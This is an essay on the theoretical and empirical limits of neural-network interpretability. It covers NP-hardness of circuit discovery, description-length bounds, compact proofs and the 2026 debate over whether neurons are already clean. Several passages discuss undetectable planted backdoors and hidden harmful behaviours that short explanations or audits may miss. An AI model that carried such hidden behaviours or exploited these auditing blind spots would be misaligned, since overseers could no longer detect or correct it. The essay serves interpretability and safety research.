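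The 2024 paper lists the width of the whole network among the quantities that don't help, but the reduction puts all the pair neurons in one layer, so the width grows with the group. The 2025 paper lists depth instead. A network that is both shallow and narrow has few neurons, so an observer can test every subset of them.

Even if an observer would accept a slightly larger circuit, no polynomial-time method can guarantee one within, say, five neurons of the smallest. The proof joins six copies of a network, so that an error of five neurons leaves at least one copy solved exactly. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out methods that can get as close to the smallest size as the observer likes, such as within 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, given more computing time. This doesn't exclude a method that always finds a sufficient circuit at most twice the smallest size, which would often be good enough.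 For necessary circuits, they rule out a guarantee of any fixed multiple too.

Allowing occasional mistakes does not help either. Under widely believed conjectures, no polynomial-time method answers the hard questions correctly with high probability on every instance, and none fails on only a small number of instances of each size.

### Questions with quick answers

Adolfi and colleagues also found useful problems that are tractable. One is finding a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the behaviour on given inputs and contains at least one known neuron whose removal would break the circuit.

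To find a circuit in a network of 1,000 neurons, the observer first chooses an order for removing the neurons. The network works with none removed and fails with all of them removed. She tests it with the first 500 removed. If it still works, she next tests it with more removed, and if it fails, with fewer. Each test halves the range she has to search, so after about ten tests she has a circuit that works and a neuron whose removal makes it fail. The rest of the circuit may still contain many neurons that do nothing useful.

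An observer can also quickly find neurons that respond strongly to every input in one set and to none in another, such as pictures with and without dogs. The observer runs the network on all the pictures and compares the activations. Checking robustness is manageable if the group of neurons is small, since a group of 20 has only about a million subsets.

For NP-complete questions, an observer can also use existing satisfiability solvers. She translates the question into a logical formula, and the solver looks for an assignment of true and false to the variables that satisfies it. Satisfiability is itself NP-complete, and solvers aren't guaranteed to finish in time, but modern ones often handle industrial formulas with millions of variables. Questions about every input usually don't translate into a formula of manageable size.

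### How small is small enough

Researchers often find circuits by removing one component at a time and leaving it out if the model's behaviour hardly changes. Conmy and colleagues automated this approach in 2023. Adolfi and colleagues don't expect this algorithm to solve the hard problems, because it runs in polynomial time, but they think it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. They suggest this is why it sometimes gives interesting results and sometimes gives circuits that are too large or fail on new inputs.

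*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four grades of minimality and illustrates them with a network that has two input bits, a and b, and six components. Component 1 copies b, components 2 and 3 copy a, components 4 and 5 output 1 if a and b differ, and component 6 always outputs 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components output 1. Components 2 and 3 cancel out, as do 4 and 5, so the network's output always equals b.

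| Grade | Meaning | Example | Tests for n components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one known component is essential | All six | About log n |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the circuit | 1 to 5 | Up to about n<sup>2</sup> |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | 2 and 4 | Up to 2<sup>n</sup> by brute force |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | 1 | Up to 2<sup>n</sup> by brute force |

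If an observer removes component 6 and then tries removing the others one at a time, she gets stuck with five components. Component 1 alone would be enough, but she can't reach that circuit without passing through circuits that fail. Hadad and colleagues base some of their guarantees on monotonicity, the property that adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. When this property holds, every locally minimal circuit is also subset-minimal, so the observer can't get stuck this way.

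The computation needed to find a circuit depends on how hard each test is, as well as on the number of tests. To test a circuit on a fixed list of inputs, an observer only has to run it. Hadad and colleagues want the circuit to match the network on all of the infinitely many inputs within a small distance of the examples. They connect the circuit and the network to the same input and use a verification program to prove that the outputs never differ by more than a set amount. Exact verification is itself NP-hard for networks with ReLUs, so programs often calculate safe bounds instead.

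The experiments applied the method to standard vision models from verification research, which are far smaller than large language models. Circuits found by testing on samples stopped matching the network after even tiny changes to the input, while the method's circuits came with a proof that they matched it throughout a whole region of inputs. An observer can therefore sometimes get a guarantee that a circuit is faithful, at least for a small network and a limited range of inputs.

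### Do trained networks have the hard structure?

Worst-case theorems have been a poor guide to practice before. In 1992 Blum and Rivest proved that deciding whether a network with two hidden neurons and one output neuron can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, yet engineers now train networks with billions of weights. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) notes that the theorem doesn't make every practical training problem hard. Similarly, worst-case theorems about circuit discovery may not make every practical case hard.

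The comparison with training has limits. Engineers can make a network larger if that makes it easier to train, but an interpretability researcher has to study the network as it is. Engineers can also check the trained network on new examples. A researcher who has found a circuit of 300 neurons can check that it works on her test inputs, but there is no known quick way to rule out a working circuit of 200.

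Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but say the available evidence suggests otherwise. That evidence is mainly that existing methods often return circuits that are too large or unfaithful. This is weak support, because a poor method can fail on an easy problem. For example, removing one component at a time from the six-component network stops with five left, although testing each component alone would find the smallest circuit in at most six tests.

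Redundancy is one kind of structure that makes the search easier. A network with many spare neurons contains more working circuits, so a search is more likely to find one, but the observer then has more rival explanations to choose from.

Restricting the inputs to realistic ones doesn't by itself remove the difficulty. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) studies the related problem of finding a set of input features that would change the network's answer and from which none can be left out. It proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves this problem for every neural network, even when the inputs come from a list of actual examples. The proof needs only one example, because the difficulty lies in the network. Proving that trained networks are easier would therefore require using some property of their weights, and nobody seems to have done this for circuits.

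Some researchers expect the worst case to be rare. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method for explaining why a network didn't give a different answer. The method divides the possible inputs into regions and searches neighbouring ones until it finds one where the network would have given that answer. With n neurons this can take on the order of 2<sup>n</sup> steps, but the researchers expect the search to usually stop early because it needs only one suitable region. This is plausible when such regions are common, but less so when the network very rarely gives that answer.

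For language models, researchers still use heuristics, methods that often work but aren't guaranteed to. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) calls circuit discovery intractable "in its naive form", citing Adolfi and colleagues, and focuses on interpreting circuits once researchers have found them. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for which the computation needed grows roughly with the square of the number of places in the model that it compares. The method doesn't guarantee the smallest sufficient circuit, so it doesn't contradict the hardness theorems.

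The lack of guarantees matters in practice. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a study of EAP-IG, a popular method that estimates the importance of connections without removing each one. In that study, paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuits the method found, even though the behaviour stayed the same. An observer who only wants a rough idea of how a model does a task can compare several such circuits for what they share. Such a comparison is much less reassuring to an auditor who has to rule out a hidden behaviour, especially one that someone may have planted. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can insert behaviours into some kinds of network so that no efficient observer can detect them, even with full access to the weights.

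## How short an accurate explanation can be

An observer with unlimited computing time could find the smallest circuit by testing every subset of a network's components, but she might still be unable to use it. A circuit with two billion weights may be a complete explanation, but nobody can read it. A shorter account may get some of the network's behaviour wrong, and how much accuracy she must give up depends on how far anyone could compress a description of what the network does.

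### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, give the example of the string 01 repeated a million times. It has two million characters, but a one-line program can print it. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. For a function, such as the one a network computes, the program must return the right output for every input.

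The choice of programming language makes little difference to Kolmogorov complexity. A program in one language will run in another with a translator added, so the complexities measured in the two languages differ by at most the translator's length. A more serious drawback is that no general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. A researcher who finds a short program has an upper limit on the complexity, but she usually can't rule out a shorter program.

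The measure also ignores how long the program takes to run. Suppose someone trains a large network on computer-generated puzzles, using a five-kilobyte script that fixes every random choice. Anyone who runs the script gets exactly the same weights, so it is a complete description of the network. But someone who reads the script won't learn how the network solves the puzzles. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes that researchers try to reduce the description length of their explanations, but concedes that standard complexity assumes unlimited computation and is a poor model of humans.

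### Counting functions and descriptions

A simple count shows that short descriptions are rare. There are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible 10-bit inputs, and a yes-or-no function can give either answer to each, so there are 2<sup>1024</sup> such functions. The number of descriptions of at most 100 bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2<sup>100</sup> = 2<sup>101</sup> − 1.

Consider functions that give a yes-or-no answer for every combination of ten binary inputs. Listing all the answers for one function takes 1,024 bits, so there are 2<sup>1,024</sup> such functions. There are fewer than 2<sup>101</sup> descriptions of 100 bits or less, and each describes at most one function, so fewer than one function in 2<sup>923</sup> has an exact description that short. Even with a limit of 1,000 bits, the share is at most about one in eight million.

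Trained networks are not random functions, however. Describing a random yes-or-no function of all 100-token prompts would take a list of about 2<sup>1,720</sup> answers, but the weights of the mid-sized language model used as an example earlier take up only about 2<sup>39</sup> bits. Any network that fits on a disk is therefore one of the rare functions with a comparatively short description. The count doesn't show whether a description much shorter than the weights exists. To fit into a 600-kilobyte book, it would have to be about 100,000 times shorter.

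### The Complexity Gap Theorem

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a result that doesn't assume randomness. Let f be the model, g a proposed explanation that also maps inputs to outputs, and K their Kolmogorov complexity. The Complexity Gap Theorem is that if

K(g) < K(f) − c,

where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x.

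To prove this, suppose that g agreed with f on every input. The shortest program for g would then also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption that it is. The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of complexity. It is a fundamental limit on observers who can only use explanations up to a given length, but it guarantees only that at least one output will be wrong.

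The error from leaving exceptions out of an explanation may hardly matter. Suppose a model answers "yes" when the first of its ten input bits is 1, with five arbitrary exceptions. Specifying the exceptions takes at most about 50 bits. An explanation that omits them is much shorter and is wrong on 5 of the 1,024 inputs, or about 0.5 per cent.

A random function is much harder to describe briefly. Any fixed description agrees with it on about half of the inputs, and Rao calculates that the chance of agreement on at least three quarters of the 1,024 inputs is at most e<sup>−128</sup>. The chance that at least one description of up to 100 bits does so well is below one in 10<sup>25</sup>. Rao states this result for descriptions almost as long as the full list of answers, which can't be right, since a 1,000-bit description could list nearly all the answers and guess the rest. The proof works only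 for descriptions of up to about 0.18 × 2<sup>n</sup> bits for n-bit inputs, or roughly 180 bits here.

The Complexity Gap Theorem applies equally to both examples. But Rao does give a lower bound on the worst error, equal to the smallest possible distance between a correct output and a different one. For yes-or-no outputs, the bound only guarantees at least one wrong answer. If outputs can vary continuously, the bound is zero and therefore uninformative, because an explanation that is wrong only in the twentieth decimal place still counts as different.

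The average error also depends on which inputs occur. An explanation simpler than the model can have an average error of zero if the inputs it gets wrong never occur, although Rao claims that the error must be above zero for any such explanation. Suppose a model answers "no" whenever the first bit is 0 and otherwise looks up the answer in a random table with 512 entries. If the first bit is always 0, the explanation "always no" is never wrong, even though an exact description of the model takes around 500 bits.

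Another of Rao's arguments comes closer to the claim that networks have too many dimensions to understand. He approximates a smooth function by dividing its input space into a grid and storing one value per cell. With ten steps along each of d dimensions, the explanation needs 10<sup>d</sup> values. Some smooth functions require a description that grows this fast, but Rao's lower bound can't hold for all of them. The average of a thousand inputs is a smooth function of a thousand dimensions, and it can be described in one line. Rao also shows that explanations that cover only a limited region can be much simpler than ones that cover every input.

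### Models that have learned a lot of facts

Suzuki and Wang connect the length of an explanation to the model's performance. Leaving out a logarithmic term and a constant, their inequality for a question x and an answer y is

−log<sub>2</sub> Q(y|x) + length of explanation ≥ C(y|x).

Here Q(y|x) is the probability the model gives to the answer y, and C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. The explanation must be completely faithful, meaning someone could calculate the model's probabilities from it to any precision. With those probabilities, a standard code can specify y in about −log<sub>2</sub> Q(y|x) bits. The explanation and those bits together form a program that produces y from x, so their combined length can't be less than C(y|x).

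The birthdays of ten thousand politicians, for example, follow no rule, as mentioned earlier. If they all fall within one century, each takes about 15.2 bits. Let x be the list of names and y the list of dates. Then C(y|x) is about 152,000 bits. A model that is certain of every correct date has −log<sub>2</sub> Q(y|x) close to zero, so a complete explanation of it needs about 19 kilobytes, roughly the length of a magazine article.

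For a single answer, the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the answer, because a program can contain the answer. It can require a long explanation when y covers many answers or includes the model's internal states, which Suzuki and Wang also allow.

They conclude that people should usually give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for an application. They assume that nobody can interpret an explanation that is too long, whatever it contains. They argue that a long explanation regular enough to follow easily would have a short equivalent. An encyclopedia is a counterexample, because it has no short equivalent but a reader can look up and understand any article. A complete account of a language model might be usable in the same way if its parts made sense one at a time, and the inequality doesn't determine whether they would.

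### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured the trade-off between length and accuracy in real but tiny networks. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The 64<sup>4</sup> (about 16.8 million) possible inputs are few enough to test them all, and the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of them on average.

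The researchers then wrote 102 kinds of computer-assisted proof that a network's accuracy is at least some value. Each proof consists of a general argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this design, and a run of that calculation on one network's weights. They measured a proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations in the run.

The proofs relied on an explanation of how the networks work. Each network attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the number it attends to most. The table of attention scores for all pairs of numbers has 64 × 64 entries, but one pattern in it is about 620 times stronger than the next. That pattern depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to, and a random table would have no such dominant pattern.

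| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Split the network into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern in the attention scores | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder error estimates | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof shows that a network is right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs made from the same numbers. For (10, 30, 50, 20), the simpler inputs have 50 as the maximum, 20 in last place, and only one other number. Because this leaves far fewer cases to check, the proof is about four million times shorter, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points, and some of the shortest proofs guarantee an accuracy of almost zero.

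The choice of proof doesn't change how accurate the networks are. The guarantee falls because the proof must assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much damage as possible. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 small effects on a score, each either 0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are independent and random, their total is usually about 0.1 in size, but in the worst case it is 1. A network that gives a wrong answer only when the total exceeds 0.5 will almost never fail, but a proof that leaves out the signs can't guarantee that.

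When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately before multiplying them, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the resulting guarantee was worthless. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, an observer who insists on a worst-case guarantee may need a long proof even when her short explanation is nearly right. They suggest accepting weaker guarantees based on what typically happens.

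At a similar proof length, the guarantees tended to be better for networks whose attention scores followed the single pattern more closely. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses compact proofs to grade explanations for both accuracy and simplicity. A count such as 34 million operations measures how much checking remains once the observer has accepted the explanation, not how much text the observer would have to read.

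Later work extended the method to transformers that do modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face) and related algebraic tasks. More detailed explanations again gave better guarantees. In June 2026, *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* applied the idea to crosscoders, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that can describe several layers together. Researchers had written the earlier proofs by hand, which the paper identifies as the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models. This obstacle is an instrument limit if software can learn to write the proofs, but the errors without structure might remain.

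### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram has a broader reason for pessimism. He calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its result with substantially less work than running it step by step. The Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science?* argues that irreducibility arises because people and AI systems must also compute to make predictions, and their computations are no more sophisticated than the process's own. Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* applies the same argument to neural networks.

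In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (August 2024), Wolfram built grids in which each cell followed one of two simple rules. He changed the choice of rule at random and kept each change that didn't make the result worse. One goal was a pattern that survived for exactly 50 steps. This process usually found complicated solutions that happened to work, although Wolfram could construct a simple one by hand. He thinks trained networks are similar. He expects no general account of how they work and thinks that forcing them to be understandable would take away much of their power.

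The grids show that training can miss an understandable solution, but it doesn't always. Gross and colleagues' transformers learned a method that can be stated in one sentence. Irreducibility also matters less for predicting a single output, because an observer with the weights can run the network. It would matter if she wanted to know what the network does on more inputs than she could ever run.

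An observer may not need every detail of a system to predict its behaviour. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2003), using cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change together in steps. In the simplest kind, a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 rules. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, kept only part of the information about each block, and looked for a rule that predicted the blocks without running the original cells.

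They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random and may be irreducible. But under this rule, three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in a row at the previous step. A solid black stretch therefore loses one cell at each end at every step, so an observer can predict that a stretch of 1,000 cells will disappear after 500 steps, whatever the other cells do.

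Not all the successes were useful. Rule 110 is the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible, and the only simple prediction they found for it was that a certain five-cell pattern never appears after the start. For 16 rules, including rule 30, they found nothing, and they didn't know whether a larger search would help. Wolfram says that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", but that these may not concern anything people care about. An observer may therefore find a short answer to her question about a network even if the network is irreducible, but she can't count on it.

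### Are the valuable capabilities the unexplainable ones?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes the stronger claim that no set of human-readable rules can cover everything a large language model does, and that the valuable capabilities are exactly the ones left out. Cheng argues that if such rules could fully explain a model, they would amount to an expert system, a kind of program popular in the 1980s that applied if-then rules obtained from human experts. Expert systems turned out to be much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that the rules cannot be a full explanation.

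Cheng confuses the expert systems that people managed to write with all the rule sets that could exist. The failures of the 1980s show that interviewing experts was a poor way to find good rules, but not what researchers might extract from a trained network. The network's own arithmetic is already a set of explicit rules if length doesn't matter. But if the rules must be short enough to read, Cheng needs evidence about how short they can be, which the history of expert systems doesn't provide.

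Cheng also argues that discrete rules can't capture variables that continuously affect one another, but the equation of a pendulum describes such variables in one line.

Even if no readable set of rules covered everything a network does, the part left out might not help it perform well. In Gross and colleagues' transformers, the explanation ignored a component that made attention depend on the order of the numbers. When the researchers set that component to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent, so in these networks, at least, it contributed nothing to performance.

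Cheng thinks interpretability research can still reduce the most dangerous blind spots, even if its explanations are only partial. He doesn't think a larger AI system would help produce a full explanation, because someone would then have to explain that system too. But an observer can check a proof without understanding how a system found it.

### When an incomplete explanation is enough

An incomplete explanation can be exact about the question an observer cares about. The model with the random table of 512 answers has no short complete description, but the statement "it never answers yes when the first bit is 0" is short and true for every input. If "yes" opens a valve and a first bit of 0 means that someone is inside the tank, that statement may be all a safety engineer needs. The engineer still has to find and verify such a property, which may be hard in a large network.

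Other questions depend on what a short explanation leaves out. Suppose someone has planted a harmful response to one of the 1,024 inputs. Describing it takes about 10 bits, and an explanation that omits it is right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. An observer who chooses the shortest explanation with high average accuracy will probably leave it out. A guarantee of 95.3 per cent has a similar weakness, because it allows the network to be wrong on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs without identifying them.

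## The 2026 neuron audit and the claim that the tools were at fault

The choice of units used to describe a network affects how long the description gets. Many researchers moved from single neurons to learned dictionaries because neurons seemed to mix unrelated things. On 15 October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that these researchers had misread the neurons. He thinks most neurons are understandable as they stand, and that poor tools and some badly designed networks made them look tangled.

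Cammarata had helped to establish the view he was now attacking when he co-wrote the 2020 paper *Zoom In*. He calls his essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. On 10 November, Goodfire published the technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote. The company has a commercial stake in the argument. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

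### Neuron 4e:55

InceptionV1 is an image-recognition model Google built in 2014. One of its neurons, 4e:55, is active on cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* presented it as a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts, and it became the field's standard example of one.

When Cammarata looked at the same images again for a single thing they might have in common, he almost immediately saw a V shape. A cat's face and a car seen at an angle both come to a point. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. Hindustan Times adds that it responds to foxes but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

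The pool table is the most useful of these examples because the label "cats and cars" gives no reason to expect the neuron to respond to it. But the label "V shape" may also be incomplete. On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. If a cat's face activates the neuron much more strongly than a plain V of the same size, the neuron is responding to something besides the V shape.

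Cammarata also reinterprets a circuit from *Zoom In* in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. He and Chris Olah had thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read back. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no published circuit that stores a feature and reads it back this way.

His largest improvement came from changing the network. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. He trained a version with newer architectural features but the same size and training data, and now judges 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer to be easily interpretable. This is much stronger evidence that networks of this kind can be interpretable than that the tools were at fault, although he says weak tools had made the old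 layer look worse than it was.

### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron branches out from its first meaning into related ones. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these meanings were unrelated.

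Superposition would instead group unrelated features only because they are rarely active together. Many other groupings would have worked almost as well, so an observer who knew one of a neuron's meanings could infer almost nothing about the others. But if the meanings developed from one another, she can use the ones she knows to look for the rest.

The two explanations also make different predictions about small networks. Cammarata trained his improved vision model at sizes spanning a factor of 300. He reports that neurons in the smaller versions covered broad concepts, such as cars in general, while those in the larger versions covered narrower ones, such as particular kinds of car. He didn't find that neurons in the small networks combined unrelated concepts.

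This contradicts the toy models of Elhage and colleagues less than it seems to. The invented features in their main experiments had nothing in common, so the networks couldn't group them by similarity, whereas real images and texts are full of similarities.

Directions can also overlap elsewhere in a network whose neurons are clean. Each neuron in a transformer adds a multiple of one fixed vector to a shared vector that later layers read. GPT-2 XL, an early language model from OpenAI, has 307,200 neurons, but its shared vector has only 1,600 numbers, so the neurons' directions must overlap even if every neuron has exactly one meaning. An observer who reads only the shared vector faces interference from this overlap, which reading the neurons one by one avoids.

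### What the percentages count

The essay's best-known figure concerns neuron poles, the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation. In most recent language models, a neuron computes two weighted sums. It applies a smooth variant of the ReLU to one of them, the gate, and multiplies the result by the other sum. If that result is 2 and the other sum is 3, the activation is 6. If the other sum is −3, the activation is −6, and the neuron pushes the shared vector in the opposite direction. The audit counts each pole separately.

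| Model | Sample | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | A description predicts the neuron's activations | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 random neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Preliminary audits of poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

The 2023 figure comes from *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI. They had GPT-4 write a description of each neuron from passages that activated it, then predict the neuron's activations from the description alone. For the 1.7 per cent, the predicted and real activations had a correlation above 0.7, so the descriptions accounted for roughly half of the variation. Cammarata calls this the project's most generous measure.

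A neuron can pass one of these tests and fail the other. The description "cat faces and car fronts" might predict a neuron's activations well enough to count as a success in 2023, but it would not count as one main meaning in 2026. A neuron with a single subtle meaning might pass in 2026 even though nobody can yet predict how strongly it responds to each word. The rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent therefore reflects both better tools and a different test. In *I Can See Everything*, a largely sympathetic review, thezvi also rejects the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent as a like-for-like comparison, and that jump involves a change of model as well.

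Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the newer figure. A neuron that is positive on French text and negative on football scores responds to two unrelated subjects, but each of its poles responds to only one. If 90 per cent of poles are clean and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both are clean in only 81 per cent of neurons. The choice of unit makes little difference in GPT-2 XL, because its neurons have no gate and their activations can hardly go below zero.

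In Qwen3-32B, another 7 per cent or so of poles have two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. These shares add up to about 100 per cent, with no category for poles with two unrelated jobs, which superposition would produce. Any such poles must either be among those not yet understood or have been misclassified.

He says that the figures depend on how far auditors look into weak activations and on what they count as one thing. For example, one neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people related to him. When he examined small samples more closely and considered only strong activations, about 97 per cent of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. The sampling error is minor by comparison, at about four percentage points either way for a random sample of 500 with a result of 70 per cent.

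There is less evidence for Kimi K3, a much larger model. Cammarata's summary mentions similar results in models of up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, and refers readers to the companion paper for details. In that paper, Tigges and colleagues study a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

### What AI agents did in the labelling

Bills and colleagues had used GPT-4 in a fixed procedure. For the companion paper, Goodfire used research agents, language models that can choose and run their own experiments, to investigate neurons and write the descriptions. Tigges and colleagues then tested the descriptions in ways that required predictions:

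- *Detection.* A second model read a description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- *Simulation.* A model used the description to simulate the neuron's stronger activations token by token. Putting these values into the network undid 73 per cent of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be undone.
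- *Input synthesis.* A model wrote text from the description, and this text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These tests provide much better evidence than a description that merely sounds right. The detection test is the easiest to pass, because random text is seldom close to what a neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5 per cent of the time, whether or not the neuron fires. In a thousand passages, the judge will raise about 50 false alarms for the one real case. As with autoencoder latents, an overly broad description can still score well.

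A description can also omit a rare role and still score well. Tigges and colleagues found a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes too. If tornadoes made up 1 per cent of the passages that strongly activate it, omitting them from the description would lower its detection score on those passages by at most about one percentage point. An auditor could reasonably count this neuron as having one role or two, since Colorado has tornadoes.

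The agents' tools made mistakes too. One tool reported unrelated jobs for a neuron that responds to the Titanic. Cammarata found that the neuron often detected that the next word would be "boat", which the tool had missed because it covered only the preceding text. In this case, with a better instrument, the neuron no longer appeared to mix unrelated jobs.

AI agents can look for several meanings in a neuron as well as for a common one. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also uses several agents, but starts from the premise that many neurons respond to multiple distinct concepts and that labelling them in a single pass misses this. The number of meanings a system finds may therefore depend partly on what its designers told it to look for.

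### A claim about the observer

Cammarata writes that polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". To call a neuron polysemantic, he says, is to say that nobody has a good explanation yet, which could be for any of five reasons:

- The tools are too weak to show what the neuron does.
- The explanations people make with those tools are bad.
- The network learned badly, because of its architecture or training data, for example.
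- The neuron branched into related meanings through recursive generalisation.
- The network packed unrelated things together through superposition.

Only the first two items on the list are faults of the observer, while the other three, including the fairly harmless recursive generalisation, are facts about the network. The list is a useful reminder to check the instruments first, but it doesn't show that they are usually to blame.

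His own examples are divided in the same way. The label for neuron 4e:55 changed while the network stayed the same. He also describes a neuron in a frontier language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on URLs in Base64, a code that turns data into letters and digits. When he decoded the URLs, he found "pr" words, and a translation of the Bengali also suggested a link to "pr". By contrast, the last layer of InceptionV1 became readable mainly after he changed the architecture. GPT-2 XL gives the cleanest comparison over time because the 2026 sample comes from the same network studied in 2023, but the criterion changed between the two.

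If calling a neuron mixed is partly a claim about the observer, calling it clean is too. People can find a connection between almost any two things, and language models are very good at it. A chain like the one from "iy" to "do it yourself" is convincing because Cammarata reports watching neurons grow during training. Someone who sees only the finished neuron could invent a plausible chain that training never followed.

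### What the critics dispute

Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thought that the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure and the 90 per cent can both be right, because researchers can name what a neuron responds to and still know very little about how the model uses it.

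Cammarata partly accepts the point about definitions. He doesn't think a single score matters much, and says he kept one because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number. He would treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings that the network processes similarly. That is a reasonable way to study a neuron, but it makes the 90 per cent figure harder to interpret. In the companion paper, Tigges and colleagues more carefully claim that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that a neuron's important activations serve a small number of functions.

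Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, group meanings less subjectively, by what a neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a prompt about a password-cracking program and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds the token "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the evangelist. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This supports Cammarata, although a neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions.

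Nanda also objects that good labels for individual neurons don't guarantee a complete picture. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Both labels would be correct without revealing the plan. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and a plan could involve more than two neurons.

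An observer can start with the active neurons and trace which ones influence which, instead of inspecting every pair. Tigges and colleagues study neurons through such circuits. Cammarata expects this work to get easier as it progresses, like a crossword in which each answer restricts the others, so understanding a whole network might be easier than understanding one part. He also expects "deception" to consist of several building blocks with a structure of their own, which is close to Nanda's point that the meaning can lie in the combination. This approach might be most of what researchers need, but Cammarata himself calls that idea highly speculative.

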